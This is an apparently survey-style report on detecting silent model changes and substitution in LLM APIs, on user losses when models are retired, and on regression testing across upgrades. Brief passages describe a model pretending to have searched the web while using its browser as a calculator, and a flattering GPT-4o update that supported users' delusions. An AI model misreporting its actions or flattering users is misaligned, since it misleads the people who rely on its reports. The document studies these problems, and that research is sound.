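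Chauvin and colleagues tested their log-probability method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. They measured how often a test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their method was right 92% of the time, repeated multiple-choice math questions 88%, and Gao and colleagues' method 67%. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on just one conversation. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that changes the model much less per step. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with Gao and colleagues' method and $332 with the math questions.

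In 2025, the researchers checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They had no record of real changes to compare with, so they counted only large jumps, where S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The invented example wouldn't have met this threshold. The researchers still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

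None of the 37 changes was on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. But the data end in December 2025, and the GPT-4.1 snapshot that Facchini tested could have changed after that. Facchini found that its investment decisions had shifted by September 2026.

The main limitation is that few services return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive by setting a minimum output length. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

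### When the service hides the probabilities

A 2026 method from some of the same researchers needs only the reply. It uses prompts that produce near-ties between tokens, like the one between "Queens" and "New York City" in the replies about Richard Feynman. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, calls these prompts "border inputs".

To find suitable prompts, a program sends random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then picks five of these and records 50 answers to each. For each later check, it sends each of the five prompts three more times. The answers should keep varying if the model hasn't changed, but after even a small change, usually only one of them appears.

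The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 low-priced endpoints. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog, which said that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 would go to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, from January 29. The test could have alerted a developer who hadn't read the changelog. Hourly checks would have cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

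This method can fail when a model's reasoning is hidden, because the tester can't see the first tokens the model writes. It failed for this reason on two endpoints in the study. Hidden reasoning is probably a bigger obstacle with the leading reasoning models, which also cost more to test.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every hour will raise about 438 a year on a service that never changes. *Log Probability Tracking* dealt with this by ignoring all but very large jumps, so it also missed small real changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses e-values, which measure the evidence accumulated across checks. The tester can look at the total after every check and stop as soon as it is convincing, without making false alarms more likely. The method also uses one fixed set of prompts for every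 service, so the tester doesn't have to search for border inputs first.

### Resellers that serve a different model

Resellers have the clearest motive to substitute a model, because they can charge for an expensive one and serve a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to give access to official models in places where the companies don't offer them. It identifies 17 such services that 187 academic papers had used. An audit of three found widespread differences from the official APIs and evidence that some endpoints weren't serving the advertised model. Some of those 187 papers may therefore report results for the wrong model.

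A test from October 2026 can check resellers of closed models, because it uses the official API as its reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colors. Models don't choose evenly, and each has its own favorites. The tester collects 50 answers to each of five such questions from the reseller. For each question, a chi-squared test, a standard way to compare frequencies, compares these answers with 1,000 stored answers from the official API. The method combines the five results so that a large difference on one question can be enough to flag the reseller.

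Miao and colleagues had each of 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, pose as each of the others. For the four models they examined most closely, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits. An audit of 250 requests cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents, plus a one-time 6 to 96 cents for the reference answers.

The test can also raise a false alarm when only the model's instructions or settings have changed. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, minor changes such as a neutral system prompt set off the alarm in up to 31% of audits. With DeepSeek Flash, moderate changes such as a request for direct answers set it off at least 99% of the time. An honest reseller that adds its own system prompt could therefore be mistaken for one that substitutes a different model.

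Differences between vendors of open models can have innocent causes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to Moonshot's reference version in how they called tools. A vendor may have quantized the model to save money or set it up incorrectly.

### Changes that tests miss

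A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from its 8-bit version. When a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version, Gao and colleagues' method did no better than chance. Miao and colleagues' method can estimate the share of substituted requests. In simulations where the real share was half, its typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and less than 2 points with 2,500.

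A provider can also recognize test prompts and send only those to the real model. Known benchmark questions and hundreds of requests to pick a color are easy to recognize. Prompts from real conversations are harder to spot, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test their method against a provider that knew how it worked. Chauvin and colleagues argue that cheating on a test would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company more than an anonymous reseller, which has less reputation to lose.

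For a closed model, the only reference is the company's own service. A tester can compare a reseller's outputs with Anthropic's, or Anthropic's outputs today with those from last month, but can't check whether Anthropic's service matched its description in the first place.

The methods are weakest against the switches that large providers are known to make, because those depend on the topic. A request to pick a color won't trigger a biology classifier or ChatGPT's safety routing. A tester could include topics that would, but the published methods mostly use short, isolated prompts, and a real switch may depend on what the user wrote ten messages earlier.

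The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 would have been especially hard to find. A test of 250 requests would have missed it about 93% of the time even if the estimated 0.03% of traffic it affected had been spread randomly over all topics. Because it applied only to frontier LLM development, a general test would have missed it every time. A tester who did ask about that topic would have had nothing to compare the answers with, because the safeguard had been in place since launch.

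### What an alarm means

A detected change may be an improvement, a decline or something nobody would notice. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability survey was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens, because the decoded tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure was related to differences in accuracy on a programming benchmark, but it explained only about 39% of the variation in those differences.

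Benchmarks measure something users care about, but they can miss a change. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A different temperature setting, which providers don't always disclose, could cause the same gap.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap test first and investigating more fully if it detects a change. This seems sensible if the investigation covers what matters to the people who depend on the service. For a company whose chatbot answers questions about medicines, that means testing whether it still gives correct doses and refuses the requests it should.

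### Benchmarks that mix two models

Evaluators can end up testing the wrong model even when nobody is trying to deceive them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's first-place score of 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index was based partly on fallback answers from Opus 4.8.

A company that wants to know what its staff will get from the product should count the fallback answers, but a researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 can do needs to separate them. Counting blocked requests as failures doesn't measure Fable 5's ability either, since the model may have been able to answer them.

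The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes an evaluation tool called Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect now records both the model the evaluator requested and the model that answered, even when sticky routing sends a turn straight to the fallback model. It also counts the fallbacks in each task, so an evaluator can filter out tasks that mixed models or report them separately.

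If the evaluator hasn't set up a fallback, a blocked request usually scores zero, which looks the same as a real failure. Inspect has an option to report an error instead. Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. If an evaluator reaches Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect ignores the fallback option and shows a warning.

Even a carefully recorded score can go out of date when the provider adjusts a classifier. Mercor, which publishes the APEX benchmarks, retested Fable 5 after it returned in July 2026 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Its scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed, as one would expect if the classifier caused the drop.

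The size of the drop gives a rough idea of how often the classifier intervened. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same benchmark, about 20 points below Fable 5's June score. If Opus succeeded at its usual rate on the tasks it took over, it would have had to take over about half of all the tasks to lower the score by 10 points. The real share could be quite different, because the blocked tasks may have been unusually hard or easy, and Fable 5 may have done part of the work on them.

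Some evaluators couldn't run their tests. Anthropic required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its reasoning puzzles secret so that companies can't train on them, declined to run its verified tests under those terms.

### Evidence from the provider

Providers can supply evidence that outsiders can't obtain from the replies alone. The table compares this evidence with the tests described so far, called black-box tests because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs.

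| Evidence | Whose cooperation it needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box test | Nobody's | The replies differ from the reference | The cause, and any topic outside the test |
| Model name in the response | The provider's | Which model the provider reports using | Whether the report is true |
| System fingerprint | The provider's | The reported configuration has changed | What changed, and whether the report is complete |
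| Replay with a shared random seed | The provider's, and a tester with the weights | The tokens match what the model should have written | Closed models, unless the tester gets access |
| Hardware attestation | The provider's and the chip maker's | Which weights and software ran | Anything outside the protected hardware |
| Cryptographic proof | The provider's | The model's calculations were correct | Current methods are too slow for ordinary use |

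The model name in the response is the most useful evidence for everyday work, because it can identify a fallback on a single message, while a statistical test would need many replies. But the user has to trust whoever supplies the name, since a dishonest reseller can put any name in the response.

A system fingerprint is a short code identifying the configuration that produced a reply. OpenAI has offered one in its API to help developers notice changes in its infrastructure. If the code and a developer's test results change on the same day, the developer has good reason to suspect that an infrastructure change affected the results. An unchanged code is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because the provider decides which changes the code reflects.

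Replaying a reply gives stronger evidence. A seed determines the random numbers used to pick tokens, so a tester who knows the seed can work out almost exactly what the model should have written. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, despite rounding. With about 300 tokens, the method could tell a 4-bit version from the original almost perfectly. The tester also needs the model's weights, so only the company or an auditor it gives access to can use the method on a closed model.

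With hardware attestation, a chip runs the model in a protected area and issues a signed statement of which software and weights it loaded. The user then has to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia chip. With 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by about 3% and made the first token of each reply take 16% longer to arrive. This slowdown seems manageable, although it might differ for a model that runs across many chips.

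Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the chip maker, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a model with 13 billion weights, that a 2,000-token reply would need about 23 days of preparation and another 18 days of proving.

Attestation could work for closed models too. A company could publish a hash of its weights, which identifies them without revealing them, and users could check that the same hash appears every day. This would show that the weights hadn't changed. But if the router and classifiers ran outside the protected hardware, it wouldn't show whether they had changed or whether the user's message had reached the model unaltered.

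## What do people lose when the model they rely on changes?

When a model changes, people can lose their skill in working with it, a product or study that depends on it, or a personality they were attached to. A better model doesn't always make up for this. In one experiment, a more accurate AI system made people do worse because they no longer knew when to trust it. Many people have grieved for a chatbot, though the behavior they missed had harmed some users. The studies mostly cover people who protested in public, so nobody knows how common this grief is.

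### Knowing when to trust the model

People who work with an AI system learn where it tends to go wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to the hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it about elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions about those patients, even though the software is more accurate overall.

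The researchers tested this idea by paying online workers to play a 150-round game. In each round, an AI assistant called Marvin classified an object as defective or not. Workers who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worker who always accepted its answers would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

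Halfway through the experiment, the researchers raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI assistant, to 85%. For one group, Marvin still got the same kind of object wrong. For another, it made no new mistakes and corrected some old ones, so it might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third, it also began to fail on objects it used to get right. Teams did better after the update without new mistakes, but the update with new mistakes left them doing worse than teams whose assistant had never improved, because the workers had to relearn its weaknesses.

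A worker who knows exactly when to distrust the original Marvin earns an average of 3.2 cents per round. In the worst case, the updated Marvin makes all its mistakes on objects where the worker has learned to trust it. If the worker doesn't adapt, average earnings drop to 0.2 cents, even though the updated Marvin is right more often.

Ordinary retraining can cause the same problem. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in the hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model always performed better overall, but it got only 40% to 76% of the cases the first had gotten right. Language models can change this way too, as GPT-4 did on a medical exam in 2023.

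The game was simpler than working with a chatbot. The game's AI, Marvin, made mistakes that followed a short rule, and workers learned at once whether each decision was right. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal or medical information may not find out for months whether the answer was right, so after an update they could go on trusting it as they trusted the old model for much longer.

### Products and studies that stop working

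Developers can often repair a prompt that stops working after an update, but when a provider shuts a model off, they have to switch to another one by a fixed date. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shut off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 in its API on October 23, 2026.

*OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), a post on the technology blog Digital Matters, reports that the shutdown included versions that customers had fine-tuned. A company that trained its own version has to train and test a replacement, because changing the model name in its code isn't enough.

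Some people may not know which model they depend on. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that their plugins may use GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI is due to remove from its API in January 2027.

Researchers lose the ability to repeat their experiments. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language research and found that 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers had used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement or shut off, and 34.3% had used at least one that was already shut off. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they had used from these companies was shut off.

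Only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot. For the rest, a researcher might not know which version to run even if it were still available. Dong and colleagues also cite a review of 85 studies based on OpenAI models, which found none that others could fully reproduce, partly because some models had been retired. The findings may still be correct, and may hold for newer models, but nobody can check the original results by running the same experiments.

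Researchers can lose the ability to reproduce a study when the model it used is retired, sometimes before the study is published. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In about 42% of cases, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was retired in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that used it appeared after that. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a closed model, a GPT-4o snapshot, to read the abstracts.

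*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) compared eight models through a provider's API. A month later, the provider had withdrawn four of them. Ten of the fifteen models originally named for the study were gone. The researchers concluded that nobody could run the study as specified. But one of the missing models was Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published, so anyone with suitable hardware could still run it and repeat part of the study.

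Withdrawing a model can also threaten a study in progress. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) describes an experiment with students that used Codex, then the name of an OpenAI model for writing code. In the middle of the study, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week, but postponed the withdrawal after public concern. The researchers advised others to use open models, even though these might perform worse and require expensive hardware.

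### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. Most users could no longer select GPT-4o. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that people were mourning models they had treated as therapists, friends and romantic partners. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days.

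When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT on January 29, 2026, it said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and style (OpenAI, 2026, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). It also said that newer models now offered more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, but business and education customers could keep using it in their custom assistants until April 3.

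The 0.1% figure means few people still used GPT-4o, but it doesn't measure how much the model mattered to them. It is also 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If the figure includes free users, the share was higher among people who could choose GPT-4o.

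The #keep4o protest continued after the retirement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, described supporters asking OpenAI in October to release the model's weights or at least preserve them. People have missed other models too. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that fans of GPT-5.6 considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

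### What the protesters said

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% expressed attachment to it. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around them. Others called it a friend or a source of comfort.

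The way OpenAI made the change also seems to have mattered. In Lai's study, posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to discuss users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This doesn't show that losing the choice caused people to raise their rights, but it suggests that some objected to having no say as well as to losing the model.

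For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted them using Wu's categories and classified 22,879 as giving a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it. The table shows how often each reason appeared. A post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
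| Its style or the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights or fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalized help or shared history | 11.4% |

These figures describe posts in a protest, not ChatGPT users in general. People who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had little reason to use the hashtag. A few active people can also have a large effect on the figures. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. The studies are good evidence of the serious loss some people felt and how they explained it, but they can't show what share of users felt the same.

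In the forum post *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, Diana (2025) gave GPT-4o's earlier creative writing 14 out of 14 and its recent writing 4. Diana chose the criteria and knew which examples were new when scoring them. Other users in the thread disagreed about whether GPT-4o had changed, and some suspected that GPT-5 had written the replies. OpenAI's safety routing made that possible, but the scores can't show which model wrote them.

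### Replika users after the 2023 change

Replika is an app whose AI companions many people treat as friends or partners. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had responded to flirting now said "let's change the subject". On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

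*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts by 3,784 users of Reddit's Replika communities in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The share of negative posts didn't rise like this in the same period of 2022 or after another Replika update, so the rise probably wasn't due to the season or a general dislike of updates.

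Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The count is rough because a program found these posts by searching for phrases such as "I feel alone". The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, but 32 of those blamed changes to Replika.

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed Replika users directly. In one survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In another, 120 users expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing a favorite car, app or brand, but less than losing a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from online Replika communities, where the most devoted users are likely to gather.

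In an experiment to test cause and effect, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update that either made their companion turn cold and reject them or left it unchanged. Half were also told they could go back to the old version. The table shows how much the users expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Imagined update | No option to go back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion stays the same | 8 | 16 |
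| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to go back reduced the expected grief after a cold update but didn't remove it. The option slightly increased the grief of people whose companion hadn't changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

In another experiment, people expected to mourn slightly more even when the update only improved the companion's understanding of language (21 versus 14). Participants were predicting their reactions to imaginary updates, so real reactions could be weaker or stronger.

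### When the old behavior did harm

People may want to keep behavior that is bad for them. For example, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 supported some users' delusions. A person with a delusion may find a model warm when it agrees with them and cold when it challenges them, so their preference for agreement is weak evidence that it was good for them.

Replika's old behavior had also upset people. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined users' complaints about unwanted sexual messages. Some said the chatbot continued after they told it they were minors. The users who grieved for erotic role-play and those it harmed may have been different people, but restoring the old behavior for everyone would have put the harmed users at risk again.

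Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested whether newer OpenAI models had really become less empathetic. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and attachment to a chatbot, five times with each of three models. An automated judge from their own company scored the 2,100 replies.

| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
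|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but worse at avoiding unsafe advice. The largest gap came in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming. GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

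These results are a good reason not to treat GPT-4o's manner as a sign of safety, but they don't show that its users imagined their loss. Two replies can get the same score for empathy and sound very different, and many users missed a particular voice. Keeman and Keeman also tested the models through the API, without real users, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, so the comparison may not match what subscribers experienced in ChatGPT.

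A company therefore has good reason to remove dangerous behavior even if users object, but it doesn't have to remove everything they liked. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with a delusion, and a writer who misses GPT-4o's prose style may have no interest in its flattery.

### A change of tone in a distressed conversation

ChatGPT's safety routing can switch models while a person is in distress, but nobody seems to have tested whether the switch helps or hurts them. The closest evidence is about refusals, in which a chatbot stops engaging or sends the person elsewhere.

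Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers. Both groups rated descriptions of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. On average, they rated the effect as slightly harmful within the same day (3.49) and about neutral in the longer term (4.07). But the descriptions came from news stories and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented, and only 13 of the 32 users had experienced such a refusal.

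*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person more isolated. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis, one person said they grew frustrated because the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline. They went to sleep instead of calling. Of all respondents, 16% said they had simply gone to sleep after the conversation. The researchers considered this less good than seeking help, but a sign that the immediate danger had eased.

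A switch could also help, because the new model may recognize a crisis that the old one missed. Keeman and Keeman's scores support this possibility. But only one model handled each conversation, so the scores can't show whether someone who has just confided in one model would accept help from another that suddenly sounds different, or would close the app.

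## How can developers keep behavior steady across a change?

Developers can catch many unwanted changes before release by running saved prompts and real conversations through the new model. A company that trains its own model can also train it to keep answers the old one got right, which works best when the two models are about equally accurate. A strong model that takes over from a weaker one usually does better with a summary or a fresh start than with the weaker model's full record. When a weak model takes over, a stronger model's record helps it. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and agent tasks, and hardly any of it covers tone or whether the new model keeps the old one's promises.

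### Regression tests

A regression test reruns saved inputs after a change to check that what worked before still works. With ordinary software, a program can compare the new output with the old one exactly. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) says exact comparison doesn't suit language models, because their wording varies even when nothing has changed. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) also notes that people may disagree about what counts as correct, and that models are sensitive to how a prompt is written. A team therefore has to check properties of a reply, such as whether it gives the right dose or asks before deleting a file, and run each case several times.

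In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two versions of a small Llama model on 2,000 exam questions. Repeated runs showed a reliable change on 425 questions, but a single run at temperature zero missed 42% of them. A quarter of the changes it did flag were probably noise.

Cacioli suggests that three runs per question give fairly reliable scores. That may be enough for an overall picture, but it can't show a change on any one question. Even if the old model is right all three times and the new one is wrong all three times, chance would produce a gap that large 10% of the time. With four runs each, that falls to 3%. A team with hundreds of questions needs more runs than that, because some questions will appear to change by luck.

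### How an average can hide broken cases

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is usually the number of negative flips divided by the number of cases tested.

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 1 and its successor, Llama 2, in the same way for HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Accuracy barely changed, from 72.74% to 72.91%. But for every 10,000 questions, Llama 2 corrected 1,044 of Llama 1's wrong answers and got 1,027 questions wrong that Llama 1 had answered correctly, a negative flip rate of 10.27%. A user who switched to Llama 2 would have lost about one in seven of Llama 1's correct answers.

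Recent commercial models show the same pattern. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
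|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

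Xu and Wu deliberately picked tests on which these models were often inconsistent, so easier questions would probably show fewer changes.

Some of the cases that an upgrade breaks are easy to repair. The instruction test has a strict score and a loose one that ignores small formatting differences. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points but the loose score by only 0.04. Software that needs the exact format would fail more often after this upgrade, but a developer could probably fix most of the failures by cleaning up the formatting of the replies.

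Breaking down the results by subject also helps. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 3 overall in Cacioli's test, but in physics it got reliably worse on more questions than it improved on. A company that sells physics tutoring would want to know that before upgrading.

The main drawback of such tests is the number of requests they require. Xu and Wu needed 45,000 per model. A team with 100 cases of its own could run each one ten times, for a total of 1,000 requests. This would catch a case that goes from nearly always right to mostly wrong but miss subtler changes.

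### Replaying real conversations

Saved prompts cover only situations the team thought of, and many start from an empty conversation. Before upgrading a model or adding a fallback, Khraishi and colleagues recommend also running a "handoff regression", in which the candidate model continues saved conversations that the old model began.

OpenAI has tested a large-scale version of this, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works as follows:

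1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations and cuts each one off after a user message.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Automated graders count how often each known kind occurs, which gives a forecast.
5. After the release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models, looking for 20 kinds of misbehavior. When a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the replay had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the replay was right 92% of the time. Those tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

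The replay was less good at forecasting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall, because many rates hardly moved. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. A team that replays conversations should therefore use the same system prompt, tools and settings as its real product.

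To separate the sources of error, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 continue both its own conversations and ones that GPT-5.2 had begun. Misbehavior rates differed between the two sets by at most a factor of about 2.5. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how another model's turns affect misbehavior in real chats, although users also asked different things in the two sets.

Tools make replay harder, because the new model might delete a real file or send a real email. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving the new model the tool results recorded in the original run. This is cheap and safe, but if the new model makes a different call, there is no recorded result to return. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools, giving it the original conversation and a copy of the code from that time. A model asked to tell real runs from simulated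 ones did no better than guessing, but few developers could afford to build such a simulation.

Replay also needs conversations that the developer has permission to use. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Replaying these chats predicted which of two models would misbehave more only 64% of the time, so a developer's own recent logs are probably much more useful. Each replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how a user would respond to a change in tone.

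### Training a model to keep correct answers

Research on preventing negative flips began with image classifiers and spread to language tasks in 2021. Early methods either combined several models or used distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old one's probabilities. Combining models costs more because the company has to run all of them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes one early approach that set a limit on the negative flip rate and then trained the new model to imitate the old one.

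MUSCLE, which researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego published in 2024, trains a compatibility adapter, a small set of extra weights for the new model. At each token in the training examples, the software checks whether the model would pick the correct one. If so, the model learns to match the probabilities of the ordinary new version. If not, it learns to match those of the old model. In symbols:

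loss = average over tokens of [m × distance from the old model + (1 − m) × distance from the new model]

Here m is 1 when the model would pick the wrong token and 0 when it would pick the right one. The table compares an ordinary update with one that used MUSCLE.

| Update | Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, MUSCLE | Negative flips, ordinary | Negative flips, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
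| Llama 1 → Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 → Phi 2 | School math | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Phi 1 → Phi 1.5 | School math | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The paper emphasizes the 40% reduction in negative flips for Llama. Part of that reduction comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to get wrong what the old model got right. Negative flips made up 38% of the ordinary update's errors. If that share had stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone would have cut the negative flip rate from 10.3% to about 7.8%, which is more than half of the improvement.

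The experiments used small models, each trained for one task at a time. They don't show whether the method could preserve a chatbot's refusals or style.

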